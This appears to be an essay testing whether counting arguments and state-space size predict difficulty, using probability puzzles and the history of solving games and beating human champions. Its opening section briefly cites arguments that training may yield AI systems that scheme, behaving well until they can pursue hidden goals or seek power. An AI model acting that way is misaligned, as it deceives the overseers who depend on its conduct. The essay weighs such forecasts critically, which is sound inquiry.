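# Do state-space sizes and counting arguments predict how hard learning and alignment are?

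## What a counting argument says and what it leaves out

A counting argument is an inference from the make-up of a set of possibilities to what will happen or how hard a task will be. For example, one might expect an outcome to have a certain property because most possible outcomes have it, or expect a good solution to be hard to find because hardly any of the possibilities are good. Creationists argue that useful proteins can't have arisen without a designer because almost no chain of amino acids does anything useful. Newspapers claimed that the board game Go was hard for computers because it has more possible positions than the universe has atoms.

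Writers on artificial intelligence have made counting arguments since at least 2008. Some argue that only a tiny fraction of possible minds would share human values, some that most goals a capable machine could be given would lead it to seek power, and some that training will probably produce systems with goals their developers did not intend, including systems that behave well only until they can act on a hidden goal (scheming). These are forecasts, so it helps to check how well the same form of reasoning has predicted outcomes that are already known.

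### From a count to a forecast

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges sets out the creationist counting argument in three steps that carry over to other subjects with little change. Someone making the argument first chooses a space of possibilities and counts its members. They then show that only a tiny share of the members have the property of interest, or that nearly all do. Finally, they conclude that the property is very unlikely to turn up or very hard to find, or, in the second case, that it is nearly certain.

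The counting is often impeccable. The trouble is in the conclusion, which needs two further inputs that no count contains.

One thing a count leaves out is a measure, a weighting over the space that turns the count into a probability. Two dice can show eleven different totals, from 2 to 12. Someone who counts totals will give seven a chance of 1 in 11. Someone who counts pairs of faces will find that six of the 36 pairs add up to seven, and give it a chance of 1 in 6. Both have counted correctly, but only the second answer matches what dice do, and the reason is physical. Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that people set up the equal chances of coins and dice themselves. They make the cubes as perfect as they can and roll them with vigour, so counting arguments work very well in casinos.

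A counting argument also leaves out how the search works. If a searcher draws blindly from a space in which a fraction *f* of the members will do, putting each reject back, the search takes 1/*f* draws on average. The inference from "rare" to "hard" relies on this formula, which holds only for blind drawing. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) imagined a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. That makes 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations, and a burglar trying them blindly would go through about half of them, or fifty billion billion, on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, with about fifty tries each. Opening the safe then takes about five hundred tries, even though it still has 10²⁰ combinations and only one of them works.

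Clicks are one kind of help. Partial results that survive an interruption are another. Simon's two watchmakers both build watches of 1,000 parts, and both run a 1% risk of interruption with every part they add. The one whose unfinished watch falls to pieces each time takes about four thousand times as long as the one who works in stable sub-assemblies of ten. Simon traced savings like these to "some kind of feedback of information from the environment". (He also warned that the safe may exaggerate the saving for biological evolution, since it treats all arrangements as equally probable.)

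### What "size" means in a game

Games are a good place to test whether size predicts difficulty, because people can count or at least estimate the positions and nobody disputes who won. In his doctoral thesis on which games computers could solve, *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (1994), the computer scientist Victor Allis distinguished two meanings of "size" and calculated both for noughts and crosses.

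State-space complexity is the number of legal positions that can be reached from the start of a game. In noughts and crosses, each of the nine squares holds a cross, a nought or nothing, which gives at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions. Because the players alternate, the number of crosses must equal the number of noughts or exceed it by one, which leaves 6,046. Removing the positions in which play continued after a win leaves 5,478. An exact count is hardly feasible for chess, but sampling can give a close estimate. In each of ten trials, Allis filled in the noughts-and-crosses board at random a thousand times and used the share of legal positions to estimate the total. The estimates ranged from 4,920 to 5,983 and averaged 5,479.

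Game-tree complexity counts lines of play instead. It is the number of endpoints in a tree that includes every legal move at every turn and is just deep enough to settle the result under perfect play. The usual estimate multiplies the number of choices at each turn over a game of typical length. For noughts and crosses that is 9 × 8 × 7 and so on down to 1, or 362,880. This is far larger than the number of positions because players can reach the same position by different orders of moves. It is also higher than the true number of complete games, 255,168, because many games end early with three in a row.

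Allis used these numbers for fairly narrow purposes. The state-space figure mainly shows whether a computer could solve a game by listing every position, which in 1994 was possible up to around 10¹¹ positions. The tree figure estimates the work for a program that searches move by move. But a program that looks at the best moves first and skips lines that can't affect the result needs to examine only roughly the square root of that number, or about 600 positions for noughts and crosses.

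Other people have used the same numbers to judge how hard a game is to solve, to play well, and to learn. Solving a game means proving its result under perfect play. Playing well requires no proof, only better moves than the opponent's. Learning difficulty is the number of examples or practice games needed to play well. These three kinds of difficulty need not rise together, and two very simple games are enough to show that size and difficulty don't always match.

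### Structure, and who can use it

Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever has no stone left to take loses. Three stones is a losing position for the player about to move, because whether they take one or two, the opponent can take the rest. Six is also a losing position, because the opponent can always bring the pile down to three, and the same goes for every multiple of three. From any other pile, the winning move is to take the remainder after dividing the number of stones by three.

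The pile can start at any number, so the game has infinitely many positions. It still has only three kinds of position, those that leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when the pile is divided by 3. Somebody who knows this can treat a pile of ten and a pile of ten million as the same problem and take one from either. "Structure" means similarities like this among the members of a space, which let a finding about one member carry over to many others. Chess has structure too, though it is much messier. A program that has examined a billion of the roughly 10⁴³ chess positions has seen practically none of them, and the same would be true if chess had a trillion times as many. How well it plays depends on how much of what it learned from those positions carries over to the rest.

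But a space can have simple structure that a given learner fails to pick up. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing one or more objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. One short rule is a complete theory of the game. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one under another, the player to move is losing exactly when every column contains an even number of ones, as with heaps of 1, 2 and 3 (01, 10 and 11).

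*Impartial Games* (2022) reports that a program in the style of AlphaZero struggled to learn Nim, and struggled more as the board grew. AlphaZero is the Google DeepMind system that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, and algorithms of its type can reach superhuman play within hours, given enough computing power. The likely cause of the difficulty is parity. The winning strategy in Nim depends on whether each column of the heap sizes, written in binary, holds an odd or an even number of ones. Changing any single digit changes the answer, so a learner that knows all the digits but one still can't tell which it is. Nim is therefore trivial to solve with the right rule but hard for this program to learn. Size matters, since bigger boards made learning harder, but it doesn't explain why Nim is hard for the program in the first place.

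### Uniform over what?

When nobody knows how a draw works, the traditional way to choose a probability measure is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence gives no reason to distinguish. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel's *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007) begins with why anyone would want such a rule: "We can't get numerical probabilities out of nothing." Probability theory only works out the consequences of a measure someone has already supplied.

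The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known problem for the principle of indifference in the late 1880s. He asked how likely it is that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. If the circle has radius 1, each side of the triangle is 1/2 from the centre, so a chord is longer than the side exactly when it is less than 1/2 from the centre.

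- Choose the two endpoints uniformly on the circumference. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first endpoint. The three corners cut the circumference into equal arcs, and the chord is long only if its other end lands on the far arc. The chance is 1/3.
- Choose a radius, then a point uniformly along it, and draw the chord at right angles through that point. The chord is long if the point lies on the inner half of the radius. The chance is 1/2.
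- Choose a point uniformly inside the circle and draw the chord with that point as its midpoint. The chord is long if the point falls inside a smaller circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area. The chance is 1/4.

All three methods use the same circle, the same triangle and the word "uniformly", but they spread chords differently by distance from the centre. The chance that a chord passes within *x* of the centre is (2/π) arcsin *x* with uniform endpoints, *x* with a uniform point on the radius, and *x*² with a uniform midpoint. At *x* = 1/2, these formulas give the three answers, 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4.

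Bertrand blamed the paradox on applying the principle to infinitely many cases, but finite versions also give conflicting answers. In *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox*, Churchill and Williams (2026) place evenly spaced points on the circle and join every pair. With 100 points, there are 4,950 chords, of which 1,650, exactly a third, are long. They also mark evenly spaced points along evenly spaced radii and take the chords that have those points as midpoints. With 100 radii and 100 points on each, there are 10,000 chords, and half of them are long. Every chord within a set has the same chance, and neither set was contrived to produce its result.

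Shackel (2024), in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox*, rejects Bertrand's midpoint method because the centre of the circle is the midpoint of every diameter, so a single point represents infinitely many chords. That leaves two answers, 1/3 and 1/2. The physicist E. T. Jaynes reached a single answer, 1/2, by requiring that the circle's exact size and position make no difference. Shackel objects that this replaces Bertrand's question with a narrower one. Read strictly, the principle of indifference rules out even less than Bertrand thought. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that it requires only that rotating the circle make no difference, and that any answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with it.

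The most recent attempt to resolve the paradox, *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026), makes the answer depend on the physical object thrown. A stick thrown across the circle gives 1/2, two pebbles give 1/3, and a single pebble thrown inside the disk gives 1/4. Once the object is fixed, one can average over all the ways of throwing it, and any average that treats stretches of equal length alike gives the uniform answer for that object. But no probability measure can both treat equal lengths alike and stay the same when lengths are arbitrarily stretched or shrunk. Averaging therefore can't determine which stretches count as equal, so the physical set-up has to.

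Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, argue that Bertrand did not refute the principle of indifference. But they also hold that no formulation of the principle can establish that its probabilities will predict what happens, which anyone forecasting from a count needs to establish.

A fair reply is that Bertrand's answers differ by at most a factor of two, whereas the shares in counting arguments are often more like one in 10⁵⁰. Someone who doesn't know which measure is right might still doubt that any reasonable choice would raise such a share to one half. That seems correct for modest changes of weighting, but feedback is a much larger change. In a thousand tries, Simon's blind burglar has one chance in 10¹⁷ of opening the safe, while the burglar who can hear the clicks is certain to open it. An extreme count is stronger evidence the more closely the real process resembles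 blind drawing.

### Checking size against known outcomes

Once we know how hard a set of tasks turned out to be, we can check whether state-space size ranked them correctly, whether it predicted how much harder one was than another, and whether some other quantity predicted better. Size can get the ranking right and the scale wrong, as it does for the clicking safe. A five-dial safe takes about 250 tries and a ten-dial safe about 500, so the number of combinations ranks them correctly. But the number of combinations rises from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰, a factor of ten billion, while the number of tries only doubles. The number of dials, which the burglar can see before starting, also doubles, so it gives the right ratio.

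## Did the size of a game predict when it would be solved exactly?

A game's size should best predict difficulty when the task is to prove the game's result, because a proof has to cover every reply an opponent could make, including bad ones. A player who only wants to win can ignore most positions, since no sensible opponent will allow them.

### Three degrees of solution

Allis distinguished three meanings of "solved". A game is ultra-weakly solved once someone has proved its result under perfect play, even if nobody knows how to achieve that result. Hex is the standard example. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. Exactly one of them always succeeds, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. In 1949 the mathematician John Nash used these facts to prove that the first player has a winning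 strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it and follow the same strategy, and then both would win, which is impossible. The same short proof works on a board of any size, but it doesn't show how to win.

A weak solution adds a strategy that secures the result from the opening position. The strategy doesn't have to exploit mistakes, so a program that has weakly solved a drawn game may answer a blunder with a move that only draws. A strong solution gives the best play from every legal position. In both cases, Allis required the strategy to run in reasonable time. Without this requirement, chess would already count as solved, because a program could eventually search the whole game tree.

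The computing time needed to solve a game depends heavily on how complete the solution is, even though the number of positions stays the same. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to get four in a row. James Allen established in 1988 that the first player can force a win, using about 300 hours of computing. John Tromp later worked out the result of every position that can arise after eight moves, which took about 40,000 hours on comparable hardware.

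### Working backwards and working forwards

Retrograde analysis starts from the end of the game. Müller (2023), in *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*, gives the basic procedure:

1. Record the result of every position in which the game is over.
2. Look at the positions one move earlier. If the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, mark a win. If every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, mark a loss.
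3. Repeat with the new results until a pass adds nothing.
4. Neither player can force a win from the positions that remain, and the rules usually make them draws.

This produces a strong solution, but it needs an entry for every position, so state-space complexity limits which games it can solve. *Games solved* (Hsu, 2013) put the limit at about 10¹³ positions from 2007 onwards, a hundred times Allis's figure for 1994. The method suits games with captures, because positions with few pieces form small groups that can be finished first. It works poorly for Othello, where almost every turn adds a disc.

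Proof by search starts from the opening. To prove that the first player wins, a program needs to find one good move at each of the first player's turns, but it must examine every possible reply by the opponent. If each turn offers *b* moves and the game lasts *d* turns, the full tree has about *b*^*d* positions, but the proof needs only about the square root of that, *b*^(*d*/2), because only half the turns branch. A program that tries weak moves first loses much of this saving.

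Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, used the known results for Connect Four to put the moves in the right order. The weak proof then visited 96 million of the game's 4.5 trillion positions, or about one in 47,000. A real solver doesn't have these results in advance, so this is close to an ideal case.

### What the 2002 survey expected

Van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) reviewed the games solved by then and sorted games by number of positions and size of game tree. They expected that any method could solve games with few positions and a small tree. Games with few positions and a large tree would be solved, if at all, by brute force, meaning by listing positions. Games with many positions and a small tree would require knowledge of the particular game, such as rules for recognising a forced win. No method of the time could solve games that were large on both counts.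 They concluded that decision complexity matters more than state-space complexity.

Sources define "decision complexity" differently. Hsu equates it with the size of the game tree, which makes the conclusion testable. *Checkers Is Solved*, an account of the checkers proof, defines it as the difficulty of making correct move decisions. That definition makes the conclusion nearly true by definition, because difficulty is what the conclusion is supposed to explain.

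The survey also forecast that awari, checkers and Othello would be solved by 2010. Awari was solved in 2002 and checkers in 2007, but Othello was not solved until 2023. The forecast for Hex was too pessimistic. In Hsu's summary, a solution on the 8×8 board was "not likely" without fundamental breakthroughs, but Henderson, Arneson and Hayward produced one in 2009. In 2010, *Solving Hex* reported that a program by Arneson, Hayward and Henderson had solved 53 of the 81 opening moves on the 9×9 board, and by 2012 Pawlewicz had solved the rest.

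Each cell in Hex is empty or holds one of two colours, so going from 7×7 to 8×8 multiplies the possible arrangements by 3¹⁵, or about 14 million. Going from 8×8 to 9×9 multiplies them by another 129 million. The first step took six years after researchers had solved every 7×7 opening, and the second took three. Larger boards were solved later, as one would expect within a single game, but the increase in size didn't predict how long each step would take. If the solvers of 2009 had found the breakthrough the survey asked for, as one could argue, then the forecast was about methods, and nobody could have used the number of positions to predict when those methods would arrive.

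### Eight solved games

Heule and Rothkrantz objected in *Solving games* that the fourfold scheme didn't fit the history. They listed Allis's size estimates for eight solved games and, where they could find it, the number of positions for which the first published solution had to store a move or strategy.

| Game | Year given | Positions | Game tree | Stored solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qubic | 1980 | 10³⁰ | 10³⁴ | 2,929 |
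| Connect Four | 1989 | 10¹⁴ | 10²¹ | not given |
| Go-moku | 1994 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 10⁷⁰ | 138,790 |
| Nine men's morris | 1996 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁵⁰ | 7.76 × 10⁹ |
| Pentominoes | 1996 | 10¹² | 10¹⁸ | not given |
| Domineering | 2000 | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁷ | 4.42 × 10⁸ |
| Renju | 2001 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 10⁷⁰ | 813,674 |
| Awari | 2003 | 10¹² | 10³² | 8.89 × 10¹¹ |

In this table, the size of a game has little relation to when it was solved. A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for perfect agreement through 0 for none to −1 for exact reversal, so it would be 1 if games had been solved in order from smallest to largest. The rank correlation between year of solution and number of positions is about −0.18, and the one between year of solution and game-tree size is 0.08.

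Some of the years are when a solution was published, not when the game was solved. Allis's program solved go-moku in 1992, Ralph Gasser solved nine men's morris in 1993, and the ICGA Journal (2002) carried the awari announcement that September. Correcting these dates gives correlations of −0.16 and 0.02, and adding checkers and Othello gives −0.01 and 0.12. These figures rule out anything close to a reliable ordering, but they can't rule out a modest effect, because with eight or ten games only a strong correlation could be distinguished from chance.

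The size of the stored solution is a much better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.77 across the six games that have a figure. But this size is known only once the game is solved, and it depends on the method. Retrograde analysis stores nearly every position, so awari's stored solution is almost as large as its state space.

Heule and Rothkrantz therefore proposed looking at features that are visible beforehand: whether captures shrink the game, whether many orders of moves lead to the same position, whether a player can make threats that the opponent has to answer, and whether a small part of the board can decide the result. On this basis, they expected both checkers and 15×15 Hex to be weakly solved within the decade. Checkers was, but in 2023 the largest Hex result on Müller's list was for a single opening move on the 10×10 board.

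### Why qubic came first and awari last

Qubic is noughts and crosses in a 4×4×4 cube, where four in a line wins. A player with three in a line and the fourth cell open threatens to win at once, so the opponent must fill that cell. During a long run of such threats, the opponent has no choices, and the tree shrinks to a single line of play. Because the cube has 192 symmetries, Allis needed to consider only 12 of the 64 × 63 = 4,032 ways to play the first two moves. In the 1980 solution, Oren Patashnik used expert knowledge to choose the moves that made no threat by hand, and had the computer look for the forced wins. The proof needed stored moves for only 2,929 of some 10³⁰ positions.

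Go-moku, or five in a row on a 15×15 board, has far more positions than chess, but Allis's program solved it. The program first searched for winning sequences of threats. Early in the game it then preferred moves that would set up such a sequence if the opponent did nothing. The opponent has to answer such a move by disrupting the sequence, which a stone in a far corner won't do. In one example, only 35 squares could possibly disrupt it, and further checks cut these to 19. Solving the basic version of the game took just under twelve days of computer time and a search of 5.3 million positions. Allis also chose several hundred of the first player's moves by hand, less than 1% of those in the solution. An extra square on the board can triple the number of positions without adding to the proof, if a stone there can't interfere with a threat.

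Allis had picked go-moku and qubic because experience suggested that the first player had an overwhelming advantage. Professional renju uses the same board and stones as go-moku and has about as many positions, but its opening rules give the two players nearly equal chances, and Allis thought it unsolvable for the foreseeable future.

The time needed to solve Connect Four depended heavily on the method. Allis's first solution, which used rules for recognising won positions, took 350 hours. Adding one more rule and changing the search algorithm cut this to under 25 hours.

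Awari offers no such shortcuts, because players can seldom threaten a sudden win. They sow 48 seeds around a row of pits and capture some as they go, and whoever has captured more at the end wins. John Romein and Henri Bal solved the game by computing the result of all 889,063,398,406 positions on 144 processors. They also had to store the best margin each player could achieve, which takes more space than storing a win, draw or loss. In 1994 Allis had expected awari to be the next game solved if about two terabytes of disk space were available, and he blamed the delay on the game's low priority. Domineering and renju were solved first, but Allis was right about what solving awari would require. The number of positions predicted the work well once it was clear that the solvers would have to list them all.

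### Where size got the order right

That suggests comparing games that were solved mainly by massive computation. Nine men's morris (about 10¹⁰ positions) was solved in 1993, awari (about 10¹²) in 2002, checkers (5 × 10²⁰) in 2007 and Othello (about 10²⁸) in 2023. These four were solved in order from smallest to largest, but that would happen by chance one time in 24, and choosing the group after the results are known weakens the evidence. Including Pentago, which Geoffrey Irving solved in 2014, breaks the order, because it has only 3 × 10¹⁵ positions. That exception counts for less because Irving's solution was strong, while those of checkers and Othello were weak.

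Size predicted the order in which the games were solved better than it predicted the time between solutions. Checkers has more than 500 million times as many positions as awari and was solved five years later. Othello has 20 million times as many as checkers and took another sixteen years. Checkers was solved so soon because nobody had to list every position. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues built tables for every ending with up to ten pieces, then searched forward from the opening until they reached positions in the tables. Allis had thought in 1994 that this combination might work. Compulsory captures also helped, because they leave a player fewer than three moves to choose from on average and can empty the board quickly.

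Allis called the chances of solving Othello in the near future "extremely remote" because there were too many positions to list, there were too many lines to search, endgame tables were impractical, and no threats could end the game early. Allis wrote that only some undiscovered structure might allow a solution in the coming decades. Othello was solved 29 years later, through faster computers and careful tuning of a conventional search program.

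*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) describes a proof in three stages. First, the program estimated the result of every position with 50 empty squares, of which there are 2,958,551 when mirror images are treated as the same. Takizawa then selected 2,587 of these that would together prove a draw if their predicted results were right. Proving those results meant solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, for which the program searched roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in all. That is about one for every seven billion in the game, and far fewer than earlier research had predicted. Still, Takizawa holds that the difficulty of solving a game depends largely on how many positions it has. This is easier to defend for Othello than for go-moku, because the search was enormous even though it covered a tiny fraction of the game's positions.

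Games with relatively few positions can also remain unsolved. Go on a 6×6 board has at most 3³⁶ arrangements of stones, or 1.5 × 10¹⁷, thousands of times fewer than the number of positions in checkers. Müller still listed solving 6×6 Go as an open challenge in 2023. Captures in Go clear points for reuse, so a game can have more moves than the board has points.

Hidden information also makes a game harder to solve. Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. Because players can't see each other's cards, the best strategy mixes its actions at random, and a program can't work out the value of a situation in isolation. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues ran an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts its strategy towards actions that would have done better. After 1,579 rounds and 900 processor-years, the strategy was so close to perfect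 that a lifetime of play wouldn't be enough to tell the difference. They called the game "essentially solved", which is a looser standard than the exact proofs for checkers and Othello.

More recent work has tended to prove more about small games. In 2025 M. Böck published a strong solution of Connect Four, computed on consumer hardware, and *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) strongly solved a reduced version of the single-player tile game 2048. Takizawa introduced semi-strong solution, a degree between weak and strong that guarantees the best reply however many mistakes the opponent makes. For 6×6 Othello it required about 43 billion positions, 32 times as many as a weak solution. An attempt to list every position ran out of storage after 4.5 trillion, when it had reached only boards with 25 discs.

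### The games nobody has solved

Heule and Rothkrantz's table contains only solved games. If very large games are missing because they are too hard to solve, the table will make size look less important than it is.

One way to correct for this is to compare their eight games, plus checkers and Othello, with six that have no weak solution: draughts on the 10×10 board, chess, Chinese chess, 11×11 Hex, shogi and Go. This gives 60 pairs of one solved and one unsolved game. By the sizes in Hsu's table, the unsolved game has the larger tree in 57 pairs and more positions in 49. The three exceptions on tree size all involve draughts, which has a smaller tree than Othello, go-moku or renju. These results support the 2002 survey. Tree size separates the solved games from the unsolved ones quite well, even though it hardly predicts the order of the solutions.

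Tree size probably predicts better than the number of positions because it contains some information about a game's structure. Estimates of tree size depend on game length, which Allis took to be 30 moves for go-moku, 80 for chess and 150 for Go. Go-moku is short partly because threats end it early, and the same threats make it easier to solve. The number of positions doesn't reflect this. Qubic and draughts both have about 10³⁰ positions, and Patashnik solved qubic in 1980.

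Takizawa suggests that chess might be the next major game to be solved, but that this may take new theory as well as faster machines. Schaeffer was more pessimistic about computing power. Rubery, in *Mark Rubery Chess*, quotes him as saying that even computers a billion times faster "won't make a dent in chess". Chess has only about 10⁵⁰ positions by Allis's estimate, and 10⁴³ by other authors' estimates, compared with go-moku's 10¹⁰⁵. But as Heule and Rothkrantz point out, forced wins in chess usually come too late in the game to shorten a proof, and its endings are rarely decided in one corner of the board.

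## Did the size of a game predict when programs would beat the best humans?

Programs have tended to beat the best humans later at larger games, but size has been a poor guide to how long this would take and how much work it would need. A program can beat people at a game that nobody has solved. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, and chess is still unsolved.

### Sizes and dates

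Most of the sizes below come from Hsu. The tree sizes of Stratego and of two-player poker with unlimited bets come from *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022), and the rest are common estimates. The year is when a program first beat top players convincingly, or came closest to doing so.

| Game | Positions | Game tree | Year | Result |
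|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 10²¹ | 10³¹ | 1994 | Chinook took the man-machine title from Marion Tinsley |
| Chess | 10⁴⁶ | 10¹²³ | 1997 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| Othello | 10²⁸ | 10⁵⁸ | 1997 | Logistello beat Takeshi Murakami 6–0 |
| Backgammon | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁴⁴ | about 1998 | TD-Gammon lost to Malcolm Davis by eight points over 100 games |
| Arimaa | 10⁴³ | 10⁴⁰² | 2015 | Sharp beat three leading players |
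| Go | 10¹⁷² | 10³⁶⁰ | 2016 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| No-limit poker, two players | no figure | 10¹⁶⁴ | 2017 | Libratus beat four professionals |
| Shogi | 10⁷¹ | 10²²⁶ | 2017 | Ponanza beat the reigning Meijin, Amahiko Sato, 2–0 |
| Hex, 19×19 | up to 10¹⁷² | no figure | about 2020 | Polygames beat strong players |
| Fog of War chess | about 10⁴⁶ | no figure | 2025 | Obscuro beat the top-ranked player |
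| Stratego | 10¹¹⁵ | 10⁵³⁵ | 2025 | Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer |
| Generals.io | no figure | no figure | 2026 | A self-taught program beat the two strongest players |
| Bridge | 5 × 10²⁸ deals | no figure | 2022, in part | NooK beat eight champions at playing the cards, without bidding |

Some of these dates could be several years earlier or later. After six draws, Tinsley resigned the checkers match because he was ill. TD-Gammon lost its match, but later analysis suggested that it had played better than Davis apart from one terrible blunder. Allis wrote in 1994 that several Othello programs were clearly stronger than any human, three years before a match showed it. Japan's computing society declared in 2015 that shogi programs had probably overtaken the top professionals.

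Across the nine games with a tree size, the rank correlation between tree size and the year programs beat the best humans is 0.84. Across the ten games with an estimated number of positions, the correlation between that number and the year is 0.67. Both are far above the near-zero correlations for the order in which people solved games. Both measures put checkers, chess and Go in the right order.

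Part of this correlation comes from how researchers choose which games to work on. Once programs had beaten the chess champion, researchers wanted a harder game and often judged difficulty by size. DeepMind took up Stratego partly because its game tree was so large. Omar Syed invented Arimaa in response to Deep Blue, so no program could have beaten anyone at it in the 1990s. If researchers work on games from smallest to largest, programs will beat the best humans in roughly that order even if size has little to do with difficulty.

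The gaps between dates are also hard to explain by size. Chess has a game tree 10⁹² times larger than that of checkers, but programs beat the best humans at chess only three years after they did at checkers. Arimaa uses the board and pieces of chess and has about as many positions, but programs took another eighteen years to beat its best players. Arimaa's tree is much larger than that of chess, but it is also larger than Go's, and programs won at Go a year after they won at Arimaa. Shogi has far fewer positions and a far smaller tree than Go, yet its champion lost to a program a year after Lee Sedol lost at Go.

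Go on a small board is a better test, because the rules stay the same while the size changes. Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* puts the number of legal positions on a 9×9 board at about 10³⁸, fewer than in chess. Programs were still weak on that board when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and they won their first games against professionals there in 2008 and 2009.

Hex is weaker evidence against size as a predictor than it looks. Programs beat strong humans at large-board Hex only after AlphaGo, but those wins came on a 19×19 board, where, as Hsu notes, Hex and Go are of comparable size. Hex on an 11×11 board has about 10⁵⁷ positions, far fewer than Go, but no famous match establishes when programs overtook the best humans on the smaller boards.

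### Looking ahead and judging what you see

If a program can examine *N* positions before each move and tries the best moves first, it can look about 2 log *N* / log *b* moves ahead, where *b* is the number of moves each player can choose from. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. With the 35 choices of an average chess position, that would ideally let it see about 14 moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. With Go's 250 choices it would see about 9, and with Arimaa's 17,000 about 5.

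A game tree 10²³⁷ times larger than that of chess would have shortened Deep Blue's lookahead by about five moves. That is a real handicap, but it doesn't explain why Go programs of the 1990s lost to club players. Their bigger problem was that they couldn't tell who was winning in the positions they reached after searching nine moves deep.

A program needs an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position without searching ahead. In checkers, Othello and chess, programmers could build a decent one by adding up features such as material and mobility. With a better evaluation function, a program can play as well with much less search. When Michael Buro limited his Othello program Logistello to looking three moves ahead, it played about as well as the program Bill did looking eight or nine moves ahead. Logistello's advantage came from more than a million weights that Buro had fitted to 11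 million scored positions.

Backgammon programs needed a good evaluation of positions even more, because the dice multiply the possibilities at every turn. Gerald Tesauro trained a neural network, TD-Gammon, on about 1.5 million games against itself. It learned to estimate the chance of winning from the board position, and a search of only three moves was then enough for world-class play.

Nobody managed to write a good evaluation function for Go. Allis wrote that "deep search fails to mask the lack of pattern knowledge". Monte Carlo search, which appeared in 2006, was the first way around this problem. The program plays many partly random games to the end from each candidate move, counts its wins, and then plays more games from the moves that are winning more often. It doesn't need to evaluate unfinished positions because it scores only finished games, which is easy to do.

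Hsu's record of playing strength shows how much this helped. Go programs had reached the upper beginner-to-intermediate grades (1 to 4 kyu) by 2008, the first master grade for amateurs by 2010 and the third by 2011. In March 2012 the program Zen, given a four-stone head start, beat a top-grade professional. Progress then slowed until neural networks gave programs a better way to judge moves and positions. For AlphaGo, DeepMind trained one network on millions of positions from strong players' games to suggest moves, then improved it through self-play. A second network learned to predict the winner from positions in self-play games. AlphaGo used both kinds of network to guide a Monte Carlo search.

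Poker shows that a game can become vastly larger without becoming much harder. The version with fixed bets has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, and the no-limit version has a tree of size 10¹⁶⁴. Most of the difference comes from players being free to bet any number of chips. But a bet of 101 chips is almost the same as a bet of 100, so a program can treat similar bets alike and work out the details during play. Programs beat professionals at the fixed-bet game in 2008 and at the no-limit game, which is roughly 10¹⁵⁰ times larger, in 2017.

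### Forecasts that people wrote down in advance

The best early set of forecasts dates from 1990, when Allis, van den Herik and Herschberg (1991), in *Which games will survive?*, predicted how strong programs would be in 2000. Allis reprinted the list in his thesis. It had five levels:

- Solved: Connect Four, qubic, nine men's morris, go-moku and awari.
- Clearly stronger than the human champion: checkers, Othello, Scrabble, backgammon and renju.
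- Level with the champion: chess and draughts.
- Grandmaster: Chinese chess and bridge.
- Amateur: Go.

These forecasts were impressive. Four of the first five games had been solved by 2000, and awari followed in 2002. Programs had overtaken the champions in checkers, Othello and Scrabble, and were close in backgammon. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov at chess. Go programs still played at a weak amateur level. The clearest misses were renju and bridge, and by 1994 Allis had already conceded that both forecasts were too optimistic.

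Size doesn't explain the forecasters' rankings. Renju has vastly more positions than chess, but they put it a level higher. They put Chinese chess a level below chess, although the two have about the same number of positions, because fewer people were working on it. Allis thought Go and bridge would remain hard because programs lacked "the ability to gain experience". He pointed out that a human novice could beat the best Go program after a few hundred games. Programs became superhuman at Go once they could learn from games, so Allis had identified the right obstacle, though he didn't try to say when someone would overcome it.

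David Levy, an international chess master, had an excellent record of forecasting computer chess. In 1968 he bet £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and won. He later predicted that a program would first beat a reigning world champion in 1997. He expected programs to reach world-champion level at Go around 2035.

Levy gave two reasons in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, which appeared in February 2016, a month before the match with Lee Sedol. One was that Go has many more possible moves than chess, with 361 on the first turn against 20. The other was that strong Go players can't explain their judgements. They say that one side has "better shape", but they can't define shape for a programmer. Both observations are still true, but Levy wrongly assumed that players would have to explain their knowledge before a program could use it. A network could learn it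 from the moves themselves.

Other specialists also overestimated the wait. In 2001 Martin Müller, who had written a Go program, thought that a world-class one would take many decades, and Hiroyuki Iida and colleagues thought that a world-class shogi program was still a few decades away. It took about fifteen years in each case. Levy had been too optimistic about bridge, claiming in 1989 that existing technology was enough for a world-champion program based on brute-force search. Bridge has only about 5 × 10²⁸ deals, far fewer than Go has positions, but a bridge player also has to work out what the other players' bids mean.

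In 2002, Syed published Arimaa, a game played with a chess set, and offered a prize to anyone whose program could beat the best players on ordinary hardware by 2020. A turn consists of up to four steps, which gives a player about 17,000 choices. Many of these are the same steps in a different order or combine a good step with a pointless one. David Wu's program Sharp won the prize in 2015. It used the same kind of search as chess programs, but Wu had trained it on experts' games to rank the moves, so it could concentrate on the few that made sense.

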